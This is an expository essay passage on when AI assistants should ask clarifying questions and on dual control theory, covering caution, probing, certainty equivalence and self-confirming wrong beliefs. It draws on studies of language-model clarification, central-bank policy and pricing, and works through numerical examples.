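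Language-model assistants often act without asking, even when a request lacks important details. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on workplace tasks with missing information, running 100 sessions per model and providing a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, and by then an assistant could already have paid for something.

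Assistants need to judge when to ask and which questions would help, not just ask more often. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for training assistants to ask useful questions. The trained assistants asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. When the test also included clear instructions, they judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of cases. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how accurately they judged whether to ask. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on 48 tasks with ambiguous or missing information, finds that agents' questions vary in how much they could help.

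In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models do the calculation explicitly. The model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, then simulates the possible answers to each candidate question and estimates what it would believe after each one. It asks the question with the highest value if that value outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts.

Experiments compared the value-of-information method with four alternatives: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the model's reported confidence was high enough. The tasks were a guessing game, flight recommendations and online shopping. The guessing game had two versions: identifying one of 100 animals, worth 1 point, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, worth 10. In one example with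 the same penalty per question, the value-of-information method asked more questions about the disease than the confidence rule, because a correct diagnosis was worth more.

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives separately for each condition. In the guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results depended heavily on the cost of a question:

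| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

When the penalty for asking was 0.20, the best alternative method never asked. The value-of-information method still asked, and it scored below zero. With accurate probabilities, this would not happen on average, because the method would ask only when the expected gain was larger than the penalty. The fault is therefore probably in the model's belief or its simulated answers. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, and overestimating an answer's value matters most in the diagnosis task.

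### Questions, corrections and hedges

A user can also correct an assistant after it has acted, which may take less effort than answering questions beforehand. The assistant in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) considers several readings of a request and compares the expected result of asking with that of acting now and possibly being corrected.

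Their first test used questions with more than one meaning, and a language model played the user. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1. These are the results for the small Llama-3.1-8B model when the user couldn't correct it, with both the value-of-information and information-gain methods at their largest word budget:

| Method | Average number of questions | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.495 |
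| Ask until the belief is concentrated enough | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Ask for the greatest reduction in uncertainty | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Prompt the model to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| Value of information | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Sample 20 responses, take a majority vote on asking, then pick the best | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| See the correct answer first, then rephrase it | 0 | 0.619 |

The comparison with the third row is the most informative because both methods use the same model of the user but differ in what their questions are meant to achieve. Asking questions to reduce uncertainty took more questions and gave worse answers. Similarly, a 75% reliable reply can make the holiday assistant more certain without improving its booking. But the gain over ordinary prompting was small, and the 20-sample method did slightly better still, using more than three times as much text.

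At one setting, the value-of-information assistant asked 5.2 questions per conversation when the user could not correct wrong answers. When the user could correct them, it asked 2.4 questions and needed 1.2 corrections. With the same small model, the combined number of questions and corrections for every other method was higher than its number of questions when the user could not make corrections.

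The second test used cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, the assistant satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it hadn't seen. A model trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, the value-of-information assistant did about as well as one that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

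More reasoning didn't make ordinary assistants better at asking. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low", and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that it used the extra effort to write a better answer to its first reading of the request. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked few questions with any method. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided asking by giving several answers. For example, when asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. Long answers like this scored higher than the methods that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. Listing several answers is an easy way to hedge when the user only has to read them, but an assistant booking a holiday can't hedge by booking several.

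These results depend on simulated users. When people reviewed a sample of the conversations, they agreed with the simulator's verdict on 72 of 89 answers, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. Real users may therefore be easier to satisfy, which would make questions less valuable. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together.

An assistant may need to ask even when it is almost certain of the answer. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats staying silent, asking, offering help and acting as options in a single decision, but keeps a separate record of what the user has authorised. Under the value-of-information rule, an assistant with 98% belief in A books the mountains without asking. But it still needs permission if the person hasn't agreed to let it spend their money.

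### Asking about what the person overlooked

Robots face a similar problem when people teach them by demonstration. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from the laptop but forget about the distance to other people. A robot that treats this oversight as a preference starts with a wrong belief and wastes its first questions correcting it.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses an existing method to detect which features of a task a robot's teacher neglected. The robot keeps what it learned about the other relevant features but discards what it inferred about the neglected ones. It then shows the teacher two movements and asks which they prefer, choosing the pair it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. In simulations, this approach gave 13.0% higher reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The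 largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a case with two neglected features.

The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In a study with 12 people, both the corrected belief and these explanations improved what the robot learned, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. People found the questions easier to answer with explanations, but didn't clearly prefer them. In some simulations, explanations helped at first but later limited what the robot learned. If someone judges two movements only by their distance from a person, their choice doesn't show how much the laptop matters relative to that distance, and the robot needs that comparison to choose a path.

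## What do caution and probing add?

An assistant can learn by asking a question before it commits, but it also learns while helping, by changing something, watching how the person reacts, and adjusting. How much it learns this way depends on how boldly it acts. In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, introduced the term *dual control* for choosing actions both for their direct effect and for what they reveal.

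*Caution* and *probing* both affect that choice. Caution means acting less strongly because an action's effects are uncertain. Probing means acting differently to learn about those effects, which often requires acting more strongly.

### One unknown effect

Suppose an assistant drafts emails for someone who finds them too formal. Let $x$ be how far the drafts are from the tone the person wants, and let $u$ be the number of steps by which the assistant changes the tone, with negative steps making it less formal. The assistant knows how much it has changed the text, but not how far each step moves the draft towards what the person wants. Call this unknown effect $b$. The next draft then misses by

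$$x' = x + bu + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The goal is to keep the squared miss small, so each possible $b$ gives a different reward function for edits. If $b$ is near zero, the edits barely matter to this person. If it is negative, they make things worse.

Let $m$ be the mean of $b$ and $v$ its variance. The expected squared miss is

$$E\big[(x+bu+\varepsilon)^2\big] = (x+mu)^2 + vu^2 + \sigma^2$$

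The certainty-equivalent action treats $b$ as if it were exactly $m$. It makes the first term zero by setting $u = -x/m$. The cautious action minimises the whole expression. Setting the derivative $2m(x+mu) + 2vu$ to zero gives

$$u = -\frac{mx}{m^2+v}$$

With $x=4$, $m=1$ and $v=1$, and with noise left out of the costs, the results are:

| Rule | Action | Squared average miss | Added by uncertainty about $b$ | Expected squared miss |
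|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Cautious | −2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Certainty-equivalent | −4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The certainty-equivalent assistant gets the tone right on average, but its expected result is no better than leaving the drafts alone. Its mistake is to treat its estimate of $b$ as exact, whereas the cautious assistant minimizes the loss averaged over the possible values of $b$. Caution helps here because the loss from uncertainty grows with the size of the edit. In the thermostat example, uncertainty about the ideal temperature added the same loss at every setting, so there was no reason for caution.

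The cautious action is chosen only for its effect on the next draft, but a bigger edit also teaches the assistant more about $b$. If the assistant's belief about $b$ is a bell curve, its precision (one divided by the variance) rises by $u^2/\sigma^2$. This follows from the updating formula for this system in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015). With a noise variance of 1, the certainty-equivalent action raises the precision from 1 to 17, the cautious action raises it to 5, and doing nothing leaves it at 1.

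### How caution can switch learning off

A rise in precision to 5 is still useful. Problems arise when the estimated effect is small compared with the uncertainty about it. With $m=0.1$ and $v=1$, the cautious assistant edits by 0.4 of a step, and its precision rises from 1 to only 1.16. The certainty-equivalent assistant does much worse, editing by 40 steps with an expected squared miss of 1,600.

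*Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications* (Åström, 1975) describes both problems in industrial controllers. When the estimate of $b$ is near zero, certainty-equivalent controllers send very large signals, while cautious ones can send none for long periods, which engineers call the *turn-off* effect. A poor estimate leads to a small action, which does little to improve the estimate. If $b$ also drifts, as it would for a person whose tastes change, the uncertainty can grow while the controller is inactive, making it even more cautious.

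At $m=0$ the cautious assistant stops completely. Suppose $b$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so a less formal style is as likely to help as to hurt. The assistant writes two drafts and tries to keep the sum of their squared misses small. With $x=4$ and a noise variance of 1, the expected total is 35 if it changes neither draft. Changing the first draft by two steps, in either direction, raises that draft's expected squared miss from 17 to 21. But the assistant can then usually tell from the person's reaction which way they lean, so the expected squared miss for the second draft falls from 18 to about 2, and the total falls to about 23.

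The assistant that probes does better because it uses full Bayesian planning. On the last draft, the cautious action is optimal because there are no later drafts where the assistant could use what it learns.

Probing doesn't always add much to caution. In the original example, with $m=1$ and $v=1$, the certainty-equivalent edit of four steps gives an expected total of about 20.7 over two drafts. A cautious first edit of two steps lowers the total to about 14.4. Increasing that edit to 2.5 steps lowers it only to about 14.2, because the assistant already learns most of what it needs from the cautious edit.

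An assistant can also ask whether the person would like a less formal tone, without spoiling a draft to find out. Probing through actions matters more when people can't say how they will feel about a change until they see it.

### Brainard's advice to central banks

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied the same problem for economic policy. He argued that a central bank that is unsure how strongly interest rates affect inflation should respond to a shock by only a fraction, $m^2/(m^2+v)$, of what the plug-in estimate recommends. In the email example, this fraction is one half. This *attenuation principle* applies only to uncertainty about the policy's effect. If the bank is instead unsure about the size of the shock, Theil's result still applies and the bank should act on its best forecast.

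*A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* (Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver, 2019) credits Alan Blinder with making the principle well known among central bankers in the 1990s. It quotes Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, who said in 2019 that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy* (Williams, 2013) derived optimal policies under this kind of uncertainty and applied them to the situation the Federal Reserve faced at the time.

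*Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies* (Shupp, 1976) shows that uncertainty can also call for stronger action, as when a government doesn't know how long a problem will last. Suppose national income is 4 below its target, and each unit of spending closes the gap by exactly one. In the next period, the remaining gap will be multiplied by $a$, and the government can't act again. It wants to minimize the sum of its squared spending and the squared gaps in both periods. If $a$ is certain to be 1, it should spend 2.67. If $a$ has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, it should spend 3, because whatever gap it leaves might grow. Similarly, an assistant that can't tell whether a misunderstanding will fade or get worse has a reason to clear up more of it now.

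Brainard noted that correlation between $b$ and the noise matters. If their covariance is $c$, the cautious action becomes $-(mx+c)/(m^2+v)$. With $c=1$ in the email example, the best edit grows from 2 steps to 2.5. This is because the edit tends to work best when the noise would otherwise have made the draft too formal, so it partly cancels the noise.

The cautious action can also look drastic. In Shupp's second model, a government limits wages to fight inflation but also wants wages to keep up with prices. Uncertainty about how wages affect prices can make the best policy stricter, because that uncertainty matters less when wages grow less. The cautious choice is the action whose effects are best understood, which need not be inaction. For example, an assistant that has handled someone's correspondence for years may know less about the effects of stopping than of continuing.

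Dupraz and colleagues write that economists who judge policies by their worst case have usually recommended acting more strongly, but that Barlevy (2011) found cases in which a worst-case rule leads to weaker action, for the same reason as in Brainard's analysis.

### When caution defeats itself

Dupraz and colleagues accept Brainard's principle as good general advice but argue that it can backfire for a central bank. Inflation depends partly on what the public expects, and the public can anticipate that the bank will hold back.

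Suppose everyone sees a shock coming that will add 4 points to inflation. Raising the interest rate by one point lowers inflation by one point on average, with a variance of 1. If the public expects inflation to be $e$ points above target, and this adds $e$ to inflation, the bank has to deal with $4+e$. A cautious bank offsets half of it, which leaves average inflation at $(4+e)/2$ above target. People who understand the bank expect exactly that, so

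$$e = \frac{4+e}{2}$$

and $e=4$. The bank ends up raising its rate by 4 points, as much as a certainty-equivalent bank would, but inflation is on average 4 points above target. The expected squared miss is 32. It would have been 16 if the bank had ignored its uncertainty and the public had known that it would.

When a shock surprises everyone, the bank is still right to be cautious, because expectations have no time to adjust. In a second version of the model, where news reaches people gradually, the bank can hold back at first but must eventually raise its rate by the full amount. Dupraz and colleagues suggest appointing a central banker who gives uncertainty less weight than society does, and no weight if the public foresees every shock. According to a summary published by the Banque de France, the model is too stylised to show how much harm Brainard's principle does in practice.

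The bank's error is to treat expectations as fixed when they depend on its own policy. An assistant could make a related mistake by treating a person's requests as fixed when the person adapts to it. Someone who notices that it makes only half of every change they request can ask for twice as much. This would cancel the assistant's caution but wouldn't necessarily make the result worse, whereas expectations of inflation add to inflation.

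### When actions don't affect learning

A controller has a *dual effect* if its actions change how accurate its later estimates will be. In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse published an influential theorem that connects this idea to certainty equivalence. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, restate it for systems of the form

$$x_{k+1} = F_k x_k + G_k u_k + v_k$$

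Here $F_k$ and $G_k$ are known, $v_k$ is noise, and the cost is quadratic. The controller doesn't see the state $x_k$ directly, and its measurements may depend on the state in any way, including nonlinearly. The email example doesn't fit this setting because the effect of the action is unknown. An assistant would fit the setting if it knew exactly what its help does but not how far the person is from what they want.

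According to the theorem, certainty equivalence holds for all weights in the quadratic cost if and only if the actions do not affect the covariance of the controller's estimation errors. The "if" part is right because, as with the linear-quadratic-Gaussian controller, estimation errors then add only a constant to the expected cost.

Derpich and Yüksel found a mistake in Bar-Shalom and Tse's proof of the "only if" part. The proof assumes that the certainty-equivalent action is always optimal, so the error term must either not depend on the action or be smallest at exactly the certainty-equivalent action. Bar-Shalom and Tse ruled out the second possibility because the certainty-equivalent action changes with the weight on control effort, while the error term doesn't. But if the controller's estimate of the state is zero, the certainty-equivalent action is zero for every weight, so the error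 term can be smallest at that action.

In the counterexample, the controller starts with only a bell curve around zero for the state. It receives no useful measurement before its first action, and afterwards it observes only whether the new state is positive or negative. A nonzero action shifts the bell curve to one side, which makes the sign easier to predict and therefore less informative. Doing nothing keeps the curve centred, and observing the sign then cuts the variance of the estimate to about 36% of its previous value. The controller's actions therefore affect what it learns, but the certainty-equivalent action, doing nothing, is also the best one for learning.

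Derpich and Yüksel also prove that certainty equivalence holds even if estimation errors depend on the controller's policy, as long as the errors are the same across some set of policies that includes the optimal one and the certainty-equivalent one. Their example is a sensor that is exact within a range and noisy outside it. An extreme action could push the system out of range and make the estimates worse, but the policies in the set never do. By the same reasoning, an assistant in this kind of problem can safely use its best estimate if none of the policies worth considering would change what it learns, even if a reckless one would.

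### How much does probing gain?

*Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) compares five rules on small problems in which the effect $b$ of the action $u$ is unknown. In each problem in the table below, the state starts at zero. In each of two periods, it keeps 70% of its value, gains 3.5, and moves by $bu$ plus noise. The variance of $b$ is 0.5. The controller observes the state exactly, and its loss includes both the squared state and the squared action.

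Their own rule splits the future cost into three parts: what the cost would be without uncertainty, a caution term that rises with the first action, and a probing term that falls with it. MacRae and Chow had each proposed another rule that takes account of learning. To find the best possible first action, Bar-Shalom and Tse ran 10,000 simulations for each action they tried. These are the average costs:

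| Rule for the first action | Costly action, mean of $b$ is −0.5 | Cheap action, mean of $b$ is −0.5 | Cheap action, mean of $b$ is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | 18.16 | 17.18 | 24.10 |
| Cautious, ignores later learning | 17.24 | 12.53 | 24.10 |
| MacRae's rule | 17.25 | 12.53 | 24.10 |
| Chow's rule | 17.40 | 13.10 | 24.10 |
| Bar-Shalom and Tse's rule | 17.35 | 12.65 | 18.70 |
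| Best possible | 17.23 | 12.50 | 17.60 |

When the mean of $b$ is −0.5, the cautious rule comes within 0.3% of the lowest possible cost and beats the rule designed to probe. Its first action happens to be large enough to give information about $b$, and with only two periods there is little time to use more information. When the mean is zero, four of the rules do nothing in the first period and learn nothing. Bar-Shalom and Tse's rule does act and avoids most of the resulting loss, although its first action of 2.40 is larger than the best one, 1.67.

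They ran four more problems, and in one of them their rule had the highest cost of all the rules. In that problem the state after the first period doesn't count towards the cost, so probing should add little to it. The best first action was 0.85, well above the certainty-equivalent 0.34, but their rule chose 0.08. They concluded that none of the rules was superior overall and that realistic comparisons would need longer problems.

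*Adaptive Dual Control Methods* (Tse, 1974) had already reported a longer example, with three state variables and six unknown parameters. The controller had to bring one of the state variables to a target. Over twenty simulated runs, the average cost was 114 for certainty-equivalent control, 14 for a dual controller, and 6 for a controller that knew the parameters.

In a harder task, the controllers had to bring all three variables to set values. The dual controller's cost rose to 28, while the certainty-equivalent controller's fell to 104. The harder task forced the certainty-equivalent controller to act more strongly before the end, so it learned more by accident. The dual controller put more effort into its early actions because the task made knowledge more valuable.

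These gains are large, but the test favoured learning. Tse used the same true parameters in every run, and four of the six were at least two standard deviations from the controllers' initial estimates. Simpler methods often did well enough in ordinary industrial use. Åström reports that certainty-equivalent controllers that kept updating their estimates worked in paper mills, an ore crusher and a ship's autopilot.

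### Why exact dual control is rare

An exact dual controller requires working out the best action for every combination of state and belief it might reach. Tse's problem has six unknown parameters. Even if the belief about them is always a bell curve, describing it takes 6 means and 21 variances and covariances, and the three state variables bring the total to 30 numbers. A table with only ten values for each number would have $10^{30}$ entries. Åström thought numerical solutions were feasible for one unknown parameter, or two at most.

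A formula is also hard to find. Klenske and Hennig work through the email problem for two steps. The best second action depends on the updated mean and variance of $b$, which depend on the first action and the system's response to it. The result is a ratio of polynomials, and its expected cost has no closed form. Each further step makes the polynomials more complicated. Klenske and Hennig could solve the two-step case by simulation, but they knew of no successful simulation-based solutions over longer periods for systems whose state varies continuously.

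Engineers therefore use approximations. The dual controller in Tse's test first plans a path as if its current estimates were true. It then approximates the loss from small departures from that path, including the effect of the uncertainty predicted for each later step. It repeats both calculations for different values of the current action and picks the one with the lowest total loss. In 1974 a run took 45 seconds of computer time, compared with 6 for certainty-equivalent control.

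Other methods add a separate reason to explore. The controller in *Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) first finds a range of states in which the system can operate safely. It then picks the inputs that score highest on a measure of information, such as the expected reduction in the variance of its estimates. This is much easier than full Bayesian planning, but the controller may seek information that would never change a later action. Asking clarifying questions only to reduce uncertainty has the same weakness.

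A controller can also finish exploring before it starts its task. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) contrasts this approach with methods that learn while pursuing the task. It proposes a method of the second kind that keeps exploration within a budget and safety limits.

Sometimes the objective itself gives a controller a reason to explore. The controller in *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) tries to bring a system's output to an unknown best operating point. The output's expected squared distance from that point equals its squared distance from the controller's next estimate of the point, plus the variance of that estimate. The controller's action affects the next measurement, and therefore the variance, so even a controller that looks only one step ahead has some reason to explore.

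Exact formulas exist for some worst-case versions of the problem. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) gives the optimal cost for one special class of systems. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) derives an explicit controller for systems with a single input whose effect, possibly including its sign, is unknown. The controller keeps the total expected cost below a fixed multiple of the total squared disturbance, for every effect within given bounds. Until it has enough data, it may randomise its action, because any fixed action could push the system in the wrong direction. After that, it acts on its best estimate.

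In Rantzer's simulation, one component of the state grows by 10% a step if left alone. It starts small, so exploring isn't worthwhile at first and the controller does nothing for three steps. The controller then randomises its input once and quickly learns the input's effect. The method requires the controller to know how the system behaves when left alone. Rantzer lists removing that requirement and allowing several inputs among the next steps.

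## Does an assistant that follows its best estimate find out when it is wrong?

Probing usually means accepting a worse result now, so many systems never do it. They fit a model to their data, act as if the model were true, add the result to the data and repeat. The new data covers only the results of their own actions, and a wrong estimate can predict those results correctly, so the error may never show up. *Incomplete learning* happens when a system's beliefs settle on a wrong value because its actions no longer produce evidence against it.

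### A price that confirms itself

Suppose a seller sets one price a day for an item that costs nothing to make. At a price of $x$ euros, average daily sales are $120 - 10x$. The best price is €6, which sells 60 items and brings in €360. The seller doesn't know this, so every evening they fit a straight line to their past prices and sales, and the next day they charge the price that would be best if that line were true. Expected income is linear in the line's height and slope, so this rule is the same as acting on the average.

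Now suppose the fitted line is $160 - 20x$. The best price for that line is €4, where it predicts 80 sales. True average sales at €4 are also 80. The seller's forecast is right on average, so they have no reason to change it, and they lose €40 a day. Many other wrong lines have the same property:

| What the seller believes | Price charged | Predicted sales | True average sales | Daily income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
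| $180 - 30x$ | €3 | 90 | 90 | €270 |
| $160 - 20x$ | €4 | 80 | 80 | €320 |
| $120 - 10x$ (the truth) | €6 | 60 | 60 | €360 |
| $80 - 5x$ | €8 | 40 | 40 | €320 |

In each row, the action is the best one given the belief, and its average result is the one expected under that belief. Economists call this a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*.

The regression formulas explain why more data at €4 don't help. Let $V$ be the precision of the slope estimate, $\bar x$ the average past price, $A$ the number of past observations (the prior counts as some), and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in daily sales. Charging $x$ today changes the precision to

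$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \frac{A}{A+1}\cdot\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

A new observation makes the slope estimate more precise only if its price differs from the past average. With nine observations averaging €4 and a noise variance of 100, charging €4 again adds no precision, €5 adds 0.009, and €6 adds four times as much. The slope estimate also moves in proportion to $x - \bar x$, so at the average price the seller attributes any surprise entirely to the height of the line. They estimate average sales at €4 more and more exactly without learning how much sales would change at €6.

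Khezeli and Bitar (2016) make the same point about the whole price history in *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response*. The estimation error vanishes only if the sum of squared deviations of past prices from their average grows without limit. If prices settle quickly, the sum stops growing and the error persists. The problem remains even though their utility company, which acts like a seller, is risk-sensitive and cares about the revenue it can count on with a given probability.

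### Getting stuck, and a cheap repair

In 1974 Michael Rothschild found that a shop that doesn't know how demand depends on price can settle permanently on the wrong price, even if it experiments optimally. Nicholas Kiefer and Yaw Nyarko studied the same question for an unknown linear process in 1989. Later pricing researchers, including Harrison and colleagues in 2012 and Keskin and Zeevi in 2014, studied sellers who ignore the value of learning. According to *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), the remedy in the 2012 and 2014 papers is to force the price away from the one that currently looks best.

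Khezeli and Bitar (2017), in *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response*, simulated both the problem and a remedy. In their model, a company pays households to use less electricity and sells the reduction on the wholesale market, but it doesn't know how strongly households respond to the payment. They simulated 10,000 households over 2,500 days and repeated the simulation 100 times. When the company always offered the payment that looked best under its current estimates, the payment soon settled at a value that was on average far from the best one, and the total loss then grew in proportion to time.

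The repaired policy is the same except on randomly chosen days, when the company offers 8 cents more than the average of its past payments. The chance of this on day $t$ is $0.2/\sqrt{t}$, which comes to about 19 days in 2,500. With these deviations, the estimates approached the true values.

Khezeli and Bitar also prove that the repaired policy's total loss over $T$ days grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\log T$, so the average daily loss shrinks to zero. If the chance of a deviation on day $t$ falls as $t^{-r}$, deviations add a loss of order $T^{1-r}$, and the remaining estimation errors add a loss of order $T^r\log T$. Setting $r = 1/2$ makes the two losses roughly equal and gives the $\sqrt{T}$ in the bound.

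Some sellers vary their prices anyway. *Learning to bid and bundle* credits Arnoud den Boer and Bert Zwart with showing that a slightly modified certainty-equivalent policy learns when a seller has limited stock to clear each season, because the best price changes with the remaining stock. The paper's own retailer bids for online advertisements and learns in a similar way until its plan calls for a bid of zero, which brings no clicks to learn from. A single positive bid is enough to restart learning. In *Learning to Price with Reference Effects* (2017), certainty equivalence also worked reasonably well, and adding random prices didn't improve it. So an assistant is less likely to get stuck if something besides its own estimate makes its actions vary.

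### Why small adjustments are not enough

The seller in the table charges the same price every day. A real seller's estimates, and therefore its prices, would move a little with each day's noise. Any two different prices, used often enough, are enough to identify a straight line, so these small movements might seem to guarantee that the seller eventually learns the true one.

Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, prove that they generally don't. In their model, a decision maker picks a number $x$ from a fixed range in each period and observes

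$$y = \alpha + \beta x + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise. The belief about $\alpha$ and $\beta$ starts as a bell curve that rules nothing out, and Bayes' rule updates it correctly. The form of the model is also right, so we can't blame the failure on a misspecified belief. The decision maker follows some fixed rule that turns each belief into an action.

Their first theorem requires the rule to be smooth when the belief is nearly certain, and to respond to changes in the slope estimate that leave the forecast at the current action unchanged. The seller's rule meets the second condition. If the fitted line changes from $160 - 20x$ to $180 - 25x$, the forecast at €4 is still 80, but the best price falls to €3.60. Kaji and colleagues call a true value regular if both conditions hold there. At regular values, the decision maker has zero probability of learning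 the slope completely, and at almost all of them, the estimate converges to a wrong number with probability one.

The second theorem concerns particular wrong beliefs, such as those in the table. If the decision maker starts confident enough and close enough to one of them, its belief stays nearby forever with a probability as close to 1 as we like.

The proof follows the gap $D$ between the current action and the average past action. When the action depends only on the slope estimate and the belief is already close to certain, the next gap is roughly

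$$D_{\text{next}} \approx \left(1 + \frac{c\,\varepsilon}{V}\right) D$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the action responds to the slope. The multiplier is 1 on average, but repeated multiplication by a random number that averages 1 tends to shrink things. If the multiplier is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, for example, one of each leaves 75% of the original gap. A smaller gap brings less information about the slope, so the estimate moves less, and the next action moves less too. This shrinking gets weaker as $V$ grows, and most of the work in the proof is to show that it still wins.

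Responding to the evidence therefore helps stop the learning. A seller who only wants to sell 80 items a day keeps the price at €4 when estimated demand changes from $160 - 20x$ to $180 - 25x$, so their rule fails the second condition and the multiplier loses its random part. For one target-seeking rule of this kind, Kaji and colleagues prove that learning is complete with probability close to one if the initial belief is concentrated near the truth. The adjustments still shrink, but so slowly that the sum of their squares is infinite.

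They also simulated 2,000 advertisers with the same goal, the same correct model and the same initial belief, which was centred on the truth. Only the noise differed. After 5,000 periods, the estimates had practically stopped moving, and 56% of the advertisers overestimated their sales without advertising and underestimated what advertising added. The other 44% made the opposite mistake.

The theorems cover cautious rules as well as certainty-equivalent ones. In the paper's central-bank example, both kinds of rule lead to the wrong slope. Kaji and colleagues also apply their findings to AI agents told to maximise each period's result, for instance in bidding or pricing. These systems act on the average and go wrong by ignoring later learning.

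### When even a good planner stops learning

Full Bayesian planning takes account of what each action will reveal, but it does not guarantee that the planner learns the truth. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies a decision maker who plans this way and discounts the future, counting each period for a fixed fraction (the discount factor) of the one before. An optimal planner may experiment a great deal and may earn more as a result, but for every discount factor below one, it still ends up with the wrong slope with probability one at almost every regular parameter. A parameter is regular if the best action under full knowledge is unique and meets some mild conditions, which fail only in borderline cases in the pricing and advertising examples.

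The proof was difficult mainly because an optimal planner's actions need not change smoothly with its belief. Kaji and colleagues show that the actions stay very close to a smooth rule once the belief is nearly certain, and that the earlier argument still works despite the difference. As before, wrong self-confirming beliefs also persist when the planner starts out confident and close to them. A corollary is that no policy with a positive chance of learning the truth at regular parameters is optimal. If regular parameters have probability one, an optimal planner knows from the start that it will end up wrong.

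This can be rational because experiments stop being worth their cost as the belief improves. For a rough calculation, suppose the noise variance is 100 and the seller values each day's earnings 1% less than the previous day's, so an extra €1 a day for ever is worth about €100 now. Once prices have settled near the best one, moving the price by $d$ euros loses $10d^2$ euros that day and adds $d^2/100$ to the precision of the slope estimate. Each unit of precision therefore costs about €1,000, whether the seller runs a few large experiments or many small ones.

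An error of 1 in the slope shifts the price by about 30 cents, which loses about €0.90 a day. With precision $V$, the expected loss is $0.9/V$ euros a day, or $90/V$ over the whole future. One more unit of precision saves about $90/V^2$, which is more than €1,000 only if $V$ is below 0.3. Once $V$ reaches 0.3, the seller expects to lose about €3 a day out of €360 and has no reason to experiment further. A seller whose future counts for 100 times as much would stop experimenting when $V$ reached 3 and the expected loss was about 30 cents a day.

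The theorem doesn't specify the size of the final error, which could be very small for a patient planner. The errors in the paper's simulations are larger, but those simulations use fairly confident initial beliefs and a discount factor of 0.6, which makes the planner very impatient. In the pricing example, the true slope was −1. Simulated sellers who started at −1.5 ended with a median estimate of −1.57, and those who started at −0.5 ended with a median of −0.66. These results are better evidence that early mistakes can last than that patient planners make large ones.

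An infinitely patient planner has no such conflict, because it cares only about the long-run average. It can learn the slope completely as long as the total loss from its experiments grows more slowly than time. Kaji and colleagues point out that research on learning algorithms often uses this standard, so an algorithm that meets it may still experiment too much for anyone who discounts the future.

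The results also assume that all the evidence comes from the decision maker's own actions. Outside data, compulsory experiments, competitors' behaviour or natural variation could change the conclusion. The seller would learn the slope if a new sales tax kept moving the price that customers pay, or if a shop in a similar town published its sales at €6. An assistant can also ask the person directly.

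The holiday assistant faces an easier problem than the seller. Suppose it can't ask the person what they want but can see how much they enjoy each trip. At 50% belief in A, an assistant that acts on the average books the town every year. The person enjoys the town equally under A and B, so the assistant's belief never changes. One trip to the mountains loses 8 on average compared with the town, but it shows whether A or B is true, which gains 7 in every later year. An assistant that uses full Bayesian planning tries the mountains as long as each year counts for at least 8/15, or about 53%, of the year before. One trip is enough because A and B are very different. The seller has to distinguish the truth from lines that are arbitrarily close to it, although the closer they are, the less the difference matters.

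### Where best guess plus noise is nearly optimal

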